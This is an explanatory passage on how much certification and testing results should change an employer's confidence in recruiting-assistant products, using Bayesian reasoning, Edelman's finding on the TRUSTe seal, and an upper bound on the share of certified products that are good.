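Passing the document review raises the employer's confidence that a product is good from 70% to 73%, while passing the behaviour test raises it to 91%. The behaviour test is the better guide even though it fails more of the good products. If a product passes both, and the results are independent among products of the same quality, the chance that it is good is about 93%. The document review therefore tells an employer little if it has already seen the test results.

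A product that fails the document review still has a 37% chance of being good, compared with 23% for one that fails the behaviour test. Never having applied is different from failing, because the vendor may be too small to afford the fee.

Edelman used the same rule to define a seal as informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this condition, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. If a certificate for recruiting assistants had the same rates, seeing it should lower the employer's confidence from 70% to about 51%.

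Employers rarely know how many poor products pass a check, but the certifier may disclose how many applicants pass overall. This is enough to calculate a limit, because even a perfect certifier can pass no more good products than there are:

P(good | pass) ≤ P(good) / P(pass)

By TRUSTe's figure, 88% of applicants passed. If 70% of applicants were good, then at most 70/88, or about 80%, of those certified were good, and at least 60% of the poor applicants passed.

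The 80% limit depends on applicants' products staying the same during certification. A certifier that makes vendors fix their products could pass nearly everyone and still leave buyers with better products. The employer should therefore ask how many applicants failed, and how many passed only after changing their product. If most applicants changed only their paperwork, the limit still applies.
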